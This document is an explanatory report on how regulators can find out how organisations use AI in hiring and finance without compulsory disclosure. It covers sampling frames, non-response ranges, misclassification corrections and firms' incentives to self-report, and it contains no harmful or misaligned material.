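# How Regulators Learn How Organisations Use AI Without Compulsory Disclosure

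## What regulators need to know about AI use and how they can find out

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, assess loans, detect fraud and answer customers, and most of them have no legal duty to tell a regulator about it. Regulators therefore depend on what organisations agree to tell them and on what employees, customers and job applicants can add. They write to firms, run surveys, inspect firms that agree to it, supervise trials of new products, and review complaints and reports from insiders. Much of the experience with these methods so far comes from data protection authorities and financial supervisors.

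*How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an ordinary example. A company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places in its yearly recruitment drive for apprentices and graduates. Many applicants have little work experience, so the company asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete an assessment of personality traits it thinks desirable. Suppose the company bought the assessment from a software firm, and the software also ranks the applicants by score. The recruiters start at the top. Spending five minutes on each application would take them more than 800 hours, so they stop long before the bottom, and the company rejects several thousand people whose applications no person has considered.

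The regulator does not learn of this, because the purchase was a private contract, the company needed no licence for it, and the rejected applicants know they took a test but don't know what happened to their scores.

### The facts a regulator is after

About this company, a regulator would want to know:

- whether it uses AI at all, and whose product it is;
- which decisions the software affects: rejecting people, inviting them to interview, or only sorting the pile;
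- how much a human being does before a decision takes effect, for the rejected as well as the shortlisted;
- who the applicants are, and how many of them go through the software;
- what controls the company has, such as tests for bias, a notice to applicants or a way to appeal;
- what harm has followed, for instance to capable people whom the software marked down because of a disability.

UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, which is known as automated decision-making (ADM). They can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. If hiring software scores applicants but a recruiter weighs each application and treats the score as one consideration among several, the software only supports the decision and these safeguards do not apply. A single hiring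 process can include some steps that count as ADM and others that do not. In the ICO's view, filtering out applicants who answer no to a question about their right to work in the UK enforces a fixed rule and is not a "decision". Using a personality score to determine who goes forward probably is.

Whether AI use has caused harm is the hardest of these facts to find out. The ICO's inquiry into hiring examined employers' processes but not outcomes, so it could describe only potential harms.

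Few regulators have even basic information about AI use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) includes answers from 120 financial authorities about the data they collect. Only 24% collect data on how widely firms in their industry use AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Eighteen percent track the industry's dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 5% collect data on discrimination or systemic bias, although half of those surveyed put algorithmic bias among their top five AI risks. The authorities chose to answer a long questionnaire about AI, so the shares among all financial authorities may well be lower. Bank supervisors can generally demand information from the firms they license, so a lack of legal power explains only part of why the data is missing.

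### Why deployers are harder to see than providers

The software firm in the hiring case is a provider, an organisation that develops or sells an AI system. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, make much the same distinction. Under them, one organisation can be both, as when a bank builds a credit model and uses it under its own name.

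Providers are fairly easy to find because they advertise for customers and publish case studies that name the employers they serve. Deployers are far more numerous and have no such reason to publicise their use of AI. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 41% of businesses that handle digitised data use AI for at least one purpose, as do 82% of large ones. The UK had 8,335 businesses with 250 or more employees at the start of 2025, according to SME Web's *Total number of UK businesses rises*. Together these figures imply that roughly 6,500 large businesses use AI, and about two million businesses of all sizes, many of them one-person firms.

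Deployers also tend to buy their AI from outside suppliers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own tasks. These firms may know what the system produces but little about how it works. Much of the use is also invisible to the public. Four of the five most common uses among the financial firms surveyed were back-office work, such as process automation and software engineering.

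A lawsuit in California illustrates how scattered knowledge of AI use can be. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to receive and process job applications, and the case became a collective action alleging that Workday's AI recommendations disadvantaged applicants aged 40 and over. In July 2025, as HR Dive reported, the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled a set of AI features called HiredScore. The applicants could not have compiled this list themselves, because they knew where they had applied but not which features each employer had enabled.

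The *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California proposed that applicants type in the names of employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. A third-party administrator would then check the names against Workday's list. At a later stage, the parties would have to find out from Workday's customers whether the software had recommended a particular person. The applicant, the provider (Workday) and the deployer (its customer) therefore each held part of the information. The court declined to treat Workday's list as "controlling", and required Workday to pay for a second check if the list proved incomplete.

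A regulator can learn from a provider what a tool does and perhaps who has bought it, but not what the buyers do with its output. A provider may design and sell a tool to support recruiters, for example, and an overworked employer may let it make the hiring decisions. The EU's AI Act leaves the same gap. It requires providers to register high-risk systems, but a deployer outside the public sector has "no obligation to register" its use, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the register confirm.

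### Whether the organisation has to answer

The value of a reply depends partly on what would have happened if the organisation had not replied. Some regulators cannot require answers, because their remit does not cover the sector or because the law only lets them ask. The Cambridge researchers could not require answers from the financial firms they surveyed either. In these cases the organisation can refuse without penalty, so whoever is asking has to give it a reason to help.

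More often a regulator has a power and holds it in reserve. An organisation may lawfully decline to answer its letter, but both sides know that formal steps could follow. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* records that when the ICO wrote to employers in 2025, it told them that talking was voluntary but that it might still act on serious non-compliance. Such an exchange is less clearly voluntary than a university survey, because the employer can refuse but may worry about how a refusal looks.

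Disclosure is compulsory when a regulator serves a formal notice or a standing law requires organisations to report or publish what they do. Organisations then cannot choose whether to respond, and staying silent is itself a breach.

These positions describe an inquiry at a given moment, and one regulator can be in all three in the same year. It may write friendly letters to some employers, serve a notice on another, and have no standing with a foreign software supplier.

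### The voluntary sources

Voluntary engagement means letters, meetings and document requests that an organisation may lawfully decline. It suits questions that need explanation, because the regulator can ask follow-up questions or request a demonstration of the tool, but it takes staff time and reaches dozens of organisations at most. Voluntary surveys reach thousands of organisations and ask them all the same questions, so the results can be reported as percentages, but the regulator must take each answer more or less on trust.

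In a consensual audit, the organisation agrees to let the regulator inspect it. Inspectors can compare the organisation's records and systems with its own account of them. The ICO has used such audits with companies that make and sell hiring tools. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator advises or supervises selected organisations while they develop or test a product. This gives the regulator an early and unusually close view of a few systems whose owners volunteered. The AI Act defines its sandboxes as being for providers and prospective providers, which excludes an employer that only buys its software.

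Regulators can also learn from the people affected by AI use. Public perception surveys record what these people think of that use or say they have experienced, and some of them complain unprompted. Surveys and complaints are both less informative when people cannot see the system. The ICO's recent focus groups suggested that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI (ICO, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions*, 2026).

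New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and to notify candidates. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), whose department enforces the law, told a city council hearing that few complaints had come in. Employers may be behaving well, or applicants may equally never have learned that a tool had scored them, and a count of complaints does not show which.

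A whistleblower is a worker or other insider who reports suspected wrongdoing. Whistleblowers can tell a regulator what a company would not reveal in reply to a letter, for instance that the "human review" in its policy consists of one manager clicking through a list. But the regulator cannot control when these reports arrive, and one insider's account of one firm is a poor guide to how other firms use AI.

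### Four points at which knowledge is lost

Between an AI system in use and an accurate entry in a regulator's files, there are four places where the information can drop out.

Regulators choose which organisations to approach from a list called a sampling frame, which may be incomplete. A frame built from providers' published case studies will leave out employers that wrote their own software and those that asked their supplier not to name them in its marketing. Regulators cannot detect these omissions from the replies.

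Some organisations on the list may not reply. If they differ from those that do, the results suffer from selection bias, however many replies come in. Organisations that reply may also leave individual questions unanswered. The Cambridge survey covered 352 financial firms, but its figures on whether firms monitor their AI models for bias come from 263 of them. The other 89 gave no usable answer, either because they skipped the question or because they were not asked it.

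An organisation that replies may not know the answer. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, only 12% of businesses that have a website and handle personal data said that they collect such data through cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices. The survey's analysts thought that some of the rest might not know what their sites do, especially if an outside firm had built them. Organisations may likewise not know about AI inside software they buy. Simple questions can also get wrong answers. In the same survey, 4% of large businesses did not report handling any digitised data, which the analysts put down to possible misreading or survey fatigue.

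A sincere but wrong answer of this kind is a misclassification. The ICO encountered misclassification on the central question of its hiring inquiry. Most of the 37 employers thought the ADM rules were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO judged that 16 were probably making automated decisions. Sometimes organisations lack the information to answer at all. Of the 263 financial firms, 65% said they do not monitor their models for bias, and a firm that has never checked for bias cannot report what a check would have found.

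Finally, an organisation may know the answer but not give it truthfully. Candour, meaning how fully and truthfully respondents say what they know, probably fails more often through omission than through outright lies, since omission is safer. An employer can accurately write that "a recruiter reviews every shortlist" while leaving out that nobody reviews the applicants who missed it. A regulator cannot tell from the written answer alone whether the employer hid this or misunderstood the question. A clearer question helps only if the employer misunderstood.

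A hypothetical survey shows how the losses build up. Suppose 1,000 employers rank applicants with AI. The regulator has 600 of them on its survey list, and 40% of those, or 240, reply. Of these, 70%, or 168, understand what their tool does, and 90% of that group report it honestly. The regulator has then found 151 of the 1,000 users. Complete honesty would raise the total only to 168, while doubling the reply rate would raise it to 302, so a regulator that focuses on dishonest answers could be putting its effort in the wrong place.

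That arithmetic treats the four losses as unrelated, and they probably are not. An employer that has never checked its software has little to report and may not reply. An employer with something to hide has a reason to stay silent as well as to give a misleading answer. If so, the organisations missing from the file are worse than those in it, and the regulator cannot tell from the file by how much.

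## Choosing whom to ask and judging what the replies show

A regulator that wants to ask employers about their hiring software has no official list of which employers use it. It can build a sampling frame from the public traces of AI use that organisations and their suppliers leave, but each kind of trace misses particular organisations.

### Building the list from public evidence

The quickest source of employers' names is usually the customer case studies on providers' websites. These usually name the employer and the product, and often give the stage of hiring. The ICO took names from the sites of more than ten providers when it picked the 37 employers for its hiring inquiry. Case studies miss employers that wrote their own software or asked for anonymity, customers too small to impress a prospective buyer, and customers who disliked the product. They also go out of date, since a provider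 has little reason to take down a flattering page when the contract ends.

Data protection law requires organisations to tell people how they use personal information, so privacy notices can reveal employers that no provider advertises as customers. Searching these notices will miss organisations that copied theirs from a template or wrote it before they bought the tool. It will also miss employers that wrongly believe their software makes no decisions, and these are the ones the regulator most needs to find.

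*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, gives an idea of how much a careful website search finds. The law requires employers that use such tools to post a summary of their bias audit online. For the study, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports turned out to be audit reports, and several apparent notices of AI use told applicants that the company did not use AI.

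If a search found nothing on an employer's website, the employer might have had no such tool. The researchers list six other explanations: the employer had not heard of the law, thought its tool fell outside it, was still looking for an auditor, had decided to withhold the report, told applicants by email, or had put the documents somewhere hard to find. A regulator doing the same search should mark such employers "no evidence found" and keep them on the list.

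Software can search far more sites than students can. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes an earlier study of firms' AI use that ran a language model over text from more than 1.1 million websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A search that large includes small firms that no provider would feature, but it finds only what firms choose to write about, and few describe their fraud checks online.

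Job adverts help identify organisations that build their own AI systems, because those organisations have to recruit people to do it. An advert for a data scientist to "develop our candidate scoring model" is good evidence of such work. Adverts won't reveal firms that bought a finished product and needed no specialist to run it, and they sometimes describe plans that were never carried out.

Procurement records show public bodies' contracts with named suppliers, often with a price and an end date. They leave out private companies and usually small purchases. They also miss software that staff wrote themselves and AI features that a supplier added to an existing product, because neither needs a new contract. A contract's title may be as vague as "HR system".

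Freedom of information requests can fill some of these gaps, but in the UK they too work only on public bodies. An authority can refuse, for instance if an answer would help people evade its fraud checks. It may also truthfully say no when asked whether it uses "AI", even though it runs a scoring tool that its staff call a risk matrix. Asking about scores, rankings and flags works better. Individuals can demand their own data from private firms as well as public bodies, but as Counsel's *Automated state decision making* notes, a lawyer needs the person's explicit consent to make the request, and the answer covers only that person's case.

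Civil society groups have already gathered some of this information. The Public Law Project, a UK legal charity, started a register of government algorithms in February 2023 with 41 tools and had 55 by October, it reports in *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). Public bodies could also publish details of their algorithms voluntarily under an official standard dating from 2021. When the register had 55 tools, public bodies had published seven reports under the standard, and the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions had published none, the charity complained in *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent*.

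A register like this shows where campaigners and lawyers have looked, and they are more interested in policing, benefits and immigration than in, for example, a water authority's staff rota. Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making* reports that the register still listed 55 tools on 2 August 2024. The lack of growth over ten months probably reflects the charity's resources more than any pause in government automation. Entries can also go out of date. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* describes how this happened to hard-won information about the manual review of automated results when officials changed an internal procedure.

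Official registers can also have gaps. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, but City & State (2026) reported that a state audit found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

These sources list only organisations that have left a trace of using AI, so they cannot show what share of all organisations use it. For that, the regulator needs a general business register or its own list of licence holders, which also include non-users. It should still record which source supplied each name, partly because the overlap between lists helps it estimate how many users appear on none of them.

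### Targeted samples, random samples and open invitations

The ICO was looking for examples of automated hiring, so it chose employers that seemed likely to provide them and spread its choices across sectors, providers and stages of recruitment. This kind of targeted sample finds cases efficiently. The ICO found 16 probable cases out of 37 (43%), but that rate applies only to the employers it chose. The share among all UK employers is almost certainly lower, and this sample can't be used to estimate how much lower.

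A random sample can be used to estimate the share of organisations that use an AI tool. Every organisation on the list has a known chance of selection, so the regulator can calculate how far the estimate might be off by chance. If 500 firms drawn this way all answer and 30% use the tool, the figure for the whole list is probably between 26% and 34%. However, random samples are poor at finding rare practices. If one firm in a hundred uses the tool, 500 letters will reach about five users.

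A simple random sample contains very few large organisations. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56% of employment. A random sample of 500 US firms would include four or five of them. Surveys usually solve this by sampling each size band separately, taking a higher proportion of the large firms, and correcting for this when calculating the total.

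The regulator should also decide early which group its percentage will describe. Allen reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while another survey suggested that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had. Both figures can be roughly right because large firms are more likely to adopt AI. A regulator worried about unfair rejections would do better to count applicants than employers.

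Random selection cannot make up for a narrow list. *Null Compliance* chose its 391 employers at random, but mostly from organisations that had hired Cornell graduates, so its results are a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

Open invitations, such as a call for evidence or an online form that anyone can fill in, are unreliable both for finding problems and for estimating how common a practice is. Firms that are proud of their policies are more likely to reply than firms with problems, and nobody can calculate a response rate without knowing how many organisations saw the invitation. Such calls are useful for collecting opinions on draft guidance, but percentages based on the replies don't show how common a view or practice is among organisations.

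Selection bias can make even a very large survey inaccurate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. The largest invited a random selection of Facebook users and received about 250,000 replies a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people, and by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A survey with about 1,000 replies, which recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access, was about four points too high.

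The paper explains this with a formula:

error = (correlation between replying and the answer) × √((N − n)/n) × (standard deviation of the answer)

Here N is the population and n is the number of replies. With 250,000 replies from about 255 million adults, the middle term is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.01 between being vaccinated and replying is enough to produce an error of 17 points.

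### The range that silence leaves open

Suppose a regulator writes to 500 randomly chosen firms to ask whether they use a certain kind of tool. Of the 150 that reply, 60 use it. Publishing 40% as the overall rate would be right only if the 350 firms that did not reply use the tool at the same rate, and the regulator has no evidence that they do.

Since the late 1980s the economist Charles Manski has worked on what he calls partial identification, which means establishing what data can show before anyone adds assumptions. Non-response usually makes an exact figure impossible, as Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain, but it still leaves upper and lower limits. If none of the silent firms uses the tool, there are 60 users among the 500, or 12%. If they all do, there are 410, or 82%. In general:

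true use = (use among repliers × share replying) + (use among silent firms × share silent)

In the example this is 0.40 × 0.30 plus an unknown share × 0.70. The unknown share lies between 0 and 1, so the range is always as wide as the non-response rate, here 70 points. Writing to 5,000 firms would not narrow the range if 70% of them again did not reply.

A regulator that must publish one number can choose the middle of the range, as Dominitz and Manski (2024) recommend in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* for election polls when nothing is known about the people who did not answer. Here the middle is 47%, which can be wrong by at most 35 points, while the 40% figure could be wrong by 42.

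Worst-case ranges are often very wide. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among American businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Allen notes that the survey behind that figure goes to batches of 200,000 firms, and that about 20,000 replied each time in late 2025. Because about nine in ten firms did not reply, a rate of 18% among those that did is compatible with anything from about 2% to 92% overall. A further 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know, and a cautious analyst would count those as missing too.

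Hardly anyone believes that 92% of American firms use AI, but ruling that figure out requires an assumption about the firms that did not reply. An analyst who works with ranges has to state that assumption. If the regulator in the example has grounds to think that between 20% and 60% of the firms that did not reply use the tool, its range narrows to between 26% and 54%.

If 40% of the firms that reply say they use a tool, the share among all firms could be higher or lower. Firms that use the tool may stay silent because they have something to hide, in which case 40% is a minimum. Firms that don't use it may see no point in replying, in which case 40% is a maximum. *Null Compliance* reports that two rounds of emails to employers drew 26 replies, 23 of them saying that the New York law did not apply. This suggests that some firms reply readily when the answer is a simple no.

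### Why weighting by size and sector is not enough

Analysts usually correct an unbalanced set of replies by weighting. If small firms make up 60% of the population but only 40% of the replies, the analyst counts each small firm's answer one and a half times. This works well for differences between groups. AI use in the US varies with size and sector, and Allen puts it at about 33% in professional services and 30% in finance, well above the 18% for all firms. A survey with too many accountants among its replies would overstate AI use, and weighting would correct this.

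Weighting relies on the firms in each group that did not reply being similar to those that did. This assumption fails when a firm's decision to reply depends on the practice being asked about.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, 400 large and 600 small. Half of the large firms and a fifth of the small ones use the tool, so 320 firms, or 32%, are users. Suppose also that users of any size are wary, so 20% of them reply, compared with 40% of non-users.

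| | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| True users | 200 (50%) | 120 (20%) | 320 (32%) |
| Replies from users | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Replies from non-users | 80 | 192 | 272 |
| Use among replies | 33% | 11% | 19% |

Weighting by size raises the overall figure only from 19% to 20%, because it corrects each group's share but not the error within each group. Adding sector, region or age of firm to the weighting would not help either, unless the new category explained why users keep quiet.

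In the vaccination surveys, careful recruitment made more difference than the choice of weights. A government household survey with about 75,000 replies per round weighted its results by education and race, but Bradley and colleagues found that its estimate was still 14 points too high. When they applied the Facebook survey's cruder weights to the small postal survey's data, the estimate was two points too high, compared with eleven for the Facebook survey itself.

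Dominitz and Manski call weighting "useless" when the analyst knows nothing about the people who did not reply, because it leaves the worst-case range unchanged. Background facts narrow the range only if the analyst also knows something about the firms of each type that did not reply, for example that very few sole traders buy hiring software.

Repeating the survey each year does not make the trend accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, uses a two-group example to illustrate how a fixed difference in people's willingness to respond can produce an error that grows as the thing measured becomes more common. With the reply rates in the table, a rise in true use from 10% to 50% would look like a rise from 5% to 33%.

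### Pursuing a few of the silent firms

The regulator with 350 silent firms can get a better estimate by choosing 50 of them at random and following up with a phone call to a named person, a shorter question, and second and third attempts. If 40 of the 50 eventually answer and 24 of those use the tool, then between 24 and 34 of the 50 are users, depending on the last ten, or 48% to 68%. If the same range holds for all 350 silent firms, they include between 168 and 238 users. Adding the original 60 users gives 228 to 298 out of 500, or about 46% to 60%.

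The range has narrowed from 70 percentage points to 14 and no longer includes the 40% figure from the first round of replies. Of the firms that answered only after that round, 60% used the tool, so the first round had understated use.

Picking the 50 at random is essential. Suppose the regulator had instead sent a reminder to all 350 and received the same 40 replies, with 24 users among them. The possible share of users would have ranged from 17% to 79%, since any number of the remaining 310 firms could be users. The 40 answers are far more informative when they come from 50 randomly chosen firms. For the same reason, staff must not replace a firm on the list of 50 that is hard to reach with one that answers the phone.

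Fifty is a small sample, so chance affects the result. Allowing for this at the usual 95% level widens the range to roughly 37% to 68% for these 500 firms, and slightly further for the larger population they came from.

How staff follow up with a firm can also affect its answer. Survey researchers have long offered a series of income brackets to people who won't state their income. This narrows the worst-case range, but Vazquez Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (2001) point to evidence that the amounts mentioned pull answers towards them, an effect called anchoring. A caseworker who asks "you only use it for sorting, do you?" risks the same effect. The follow-up should repeat the original question or use a shorter version tested beforehand.

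The same reasoning applies to organisations that decline an audit, although persuading them to change their minds costs more than a phone call.

### Correcting for wrong answers

So far the arithmetic has ignored misclassification, and one cause of it is the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the US business survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau then changed this to "any of its business functions", and measured use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Firms had left out AI in areas such as marketing and administration because they had not been asked about it.

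Sometimes the person answering for an organisation does not know how its staff use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared European workers' reports of using generative AI in 2024 with what firms' IT managers reported about AI. In some groups, many workers used generative AI but few firms reported using AI, which could be because employees were using such tools on their own initiative.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set it out as follows:

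true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of true users who say yes, and specificity is the proportion of non-users who say no. Suppose 12% of firms say they use a tool, only 40% of true users realise they use it and say yes, and no non-users say yes. Sensitivity is 0.4, specificity is 1, and the true share is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%. Out of 1,000 firms, 300 would be users and 120 of them would say yes. Firms that knowingly deny using the tool lower the sensitivity in the same way as firms that don't realise they use it.

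The result is very sensitive to false yeses. If 5% of non-users wrongly say yes, the estimated true share falls from 30% to 20%, and if 10% do, it falls to about 7%. Such answers are plausible when AI is fashionable, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Regulators therefore need evidence for the numbers they put into the formula. They can check a subset of firms thoroughly, by reviewing documents and watching a demonstration of the tool, and compare the findings with each firm's first answer. A cheaper way to check sensitivity is to survey firms already known to be users from case studies or a provider's customer list. If 20 of them reply and eight say yes, the estimated sensitivity is 40%.

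Twenty firms is a small sample, though, and eight out of 20 is compatible with a recognition rate from about 22% to 61%, which would put the true share between about 20% and 55%. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A rapid test suggested that 5.3% of a group of pregnant women in East Africa had HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people, and the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 points, larger than the figure itself. Firms that let a provider advertise them may also be more likely than others to say yes, in which case the sensitivity among ordinary users is lower than 40%.

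Reviewers also make mistakes. New York City's enforcement agency reviewed 32 bias audits that employers had posted and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Having two people assess each firm separately and counting their disagreements would expose such errors early.

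Wrong answers and missing ones usually occur together. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) handled both for poverty rates in ten European countries by calculating ranges that allow for a limited amount of misclassification. A regulator can do a simple version of this by correcting the answers before it adds back the silent firms. In the example of 500 firms, suppose that 80% of users recognise that they use AI and nobody wrongly says yes. The 60 users among the first replies become 75, and the 24 among the pursued firms become 30. The range rises from 46%–60% to 57%–71%.

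If only 60% recognised it, the range would be 76% to 90%. A rate much below 60% would be hard to reconcile with the replies, because it would imply that more than 40 of the 40 pursued firms that answered were users.

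## Why firms speak openly or hold back

Many firms that get questions about their AI use have nothing to hide, and only the staff time puts them off replying. A firm that suspects its hiring software breaks the rules has more to think about. It can answer fully, leave out the awkward part or not reply, and its choice depends largely on what it expects the regulator to do next. Put as a formula, the firm does better to disclose when

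B + pF > qf

B is the benefit of cooperating, such as free advice or the regulator's goodwill. p is the chance that the regulator finds out if the firm stays silent, and F is the penalty the firm would then face. q is the chance that disclosure leads the regulator to act, and f is the penalty in that case, which is usually lower than F because the firm came forward.

Suppose a firm values cooperation with the regulator at £10,000. It sees a 2% chance that the regulator will discover its AI use even if it stays silent, and expects a £1 million penalty in that case. Disclosing is then worth £10,000 plus 2% of £1 million, or £30,000. If the firm also sees a 10% chance that disclosing will bring a £500,000 penalty, the expected cost is £50,000 and it stays silent. Reducing that penalty to £200,000 lowers the expected cost to £20,000, so the firm discloses. The regulator could also encourage disclosure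 by detecting more silent firms or penalising fewer of those that disclose.

| Terms as the firm sees them | B + pF | qf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p 2%, q 10%, f £500,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 | Silent |
| f cut to £200,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 | Discloses |
| p raised to 5% | £60,000 | £50,000 | Discloses |
| q cut to 5% | £30,000 | £25,000 | Discloses |

These are the firm's own estimates, and they may be badly wrong. Besides fines, the penalties include claims from rejected applicants, bad publicity and the cost of replacing the software. A manager who expects to change jobs before anyone finds out may care very little about F.

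The same calculation can lead firms to disclose small breaches but not serious ones. A firm with a flawed privacy notice might expect a £50,000 penalty if caught, and a 2% chance of a £25,000 penalty if it discloses the breach. Disclosure is then worth £11,000 to the firm, against an expected penalty of £500, so it will disclose. A firm whose software has rejected thousands of disabled applicants may expect the regulator to act on half of such disclosures. With the original penalties, disclosure is worth £30,000 to this firm, against an expected penalty of £250,000. It will stay silent unless the regulator cuts the reduced penalty below £60,000 or convinces it that it has at least a 24% chance of being caught.

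Firms can be more open when they don't realise that a rule applies to them. In the ICO's hiring inquiry, employers that wrongly thought they were outside the rules on automated decision-making had little reason to hide how their tools worked. A regulator can therefore ask what happens to an applicant with a low score before discussing whether the process legally counts as automated decision-making.

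### Why silence does not give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller with private information about quality gains nothing by withholding it, because buyers will assume the worst. Suppose firms' hiring tools have fairness scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its score and can prove it. If the regulator assumes silent firms average 50, every firm above 50 will want to show its score. The firms still silent now average 25, so those above 25 come forward too, and this continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by speaking.

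This argument assumes that disclosure costs the firm nothing, which isn't true if it could lead to a fine. It also assumes that everyone knows the firm has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, and allowed that a manager may have none to reveal. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and appear to have no news.

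The effect can be large. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms with the scores above, 650 don't know their score and 350 do. The 650 match the share of firms that did no bias monitoring in the Cambridge survey. The 350 can work out that silent firms will average about 45, so the roughly 156 that score less stay quiet. The regulator sees about 806 silent firms and cannot tell which ones know their score. If it assumed that every silent firm was hiding a low score, it would be wrong about roughly four in five of them.

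A regulator can make it harder for firms to pass as having no information by finding out which ones have it. In a later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye concluded that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A hiring-software provider could tell the regulator whether it sends employers a yearly bias report. If it does, an employer that says it has no figures has either overlooked the reports or is withholding them, and asking it for last year's report should settle which.

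### Paying a small, certain penalty

Regulators in many fields let firms report their own breaches in return for lighter treatment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages. The authority saves the cost of detecting people who report themselves, and those people swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. For example, a silent firm with a 2% chance of paying £1 million faces an expected penalty of £20,000. If the regulator charged firms that came forward slightly less than that, a firm that dislikes risk would report itself. A firm considering a breach would still expect it to cost about £20,000, so it would be no more tempted than before.

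Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that firms in this model know exactly what they have done wrong. A firm using AI often has to investigate to find out. Pfaff and Sanchirico had earlier modelled a firm that must audit itself to find its violations, but whose audit makes detection more likely because it leaves files that a court can demand or an unhappy employee can leak. If the fine is £1 million and a bias test raises the chance of detection from 2% to 10%, the firm's expected penalty rises from £20,000 to £100,000, and it may prefer not to test. One solution they proposed was to lower the fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the firm's own audit. A fine of £200,000 would bring the expected penalty back to £20,000, so the firm would no longer lose by testing.

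### Self-reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency

The most useful evidence comes from pollution regulation. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for firms that report their own violations. Each fine has one part that recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule and another that punishes. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if the firm finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days, acts to prevent a repeat and cooperates. A firm that meets the other conditions but finds the violation some other way pays a quarter of the punitive part. On a $100,000 fine that includes $30,000 of gains, the firm would pay $30,000 in the first case and $47,500 in the second. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

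Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with violations the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of the others. In one case GTE, a telephone company, admitted 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA's proposed fines, before any reduction, were also lower for the self-reported violations. Three large cases supplied 1,493 of the self-reported violations, so the 91.5% depends heavily on a few companies, but those cases can't explain the whole gap.

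The firms may have hidden their worst violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing forms than leaks. The policy also excluded some cases because they involved serious harm. A regulator running such a scheme for AI should expect firms to report missing privacy notices and late risk assessments, and should not conclude from those reports that biased rejections are rare.

Regulators may learn something about a firm from its decision to report even minor violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched facilities that had reported their own violations with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of them self-reporters. After reporting, the self-reporters had an estimated 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals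 than they would otherwise have had, and inspectors visited them 17% less often.

The improvement came from facilities with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases from facilities with recent violations fell by 7%, which could easily be chance. Inspectors cut their visits only to the facilities with clean records. The published version, by Toffel and Short (2011), concludes more broadly that firms that reported themselves improved and deserved the lighter scrutiny.

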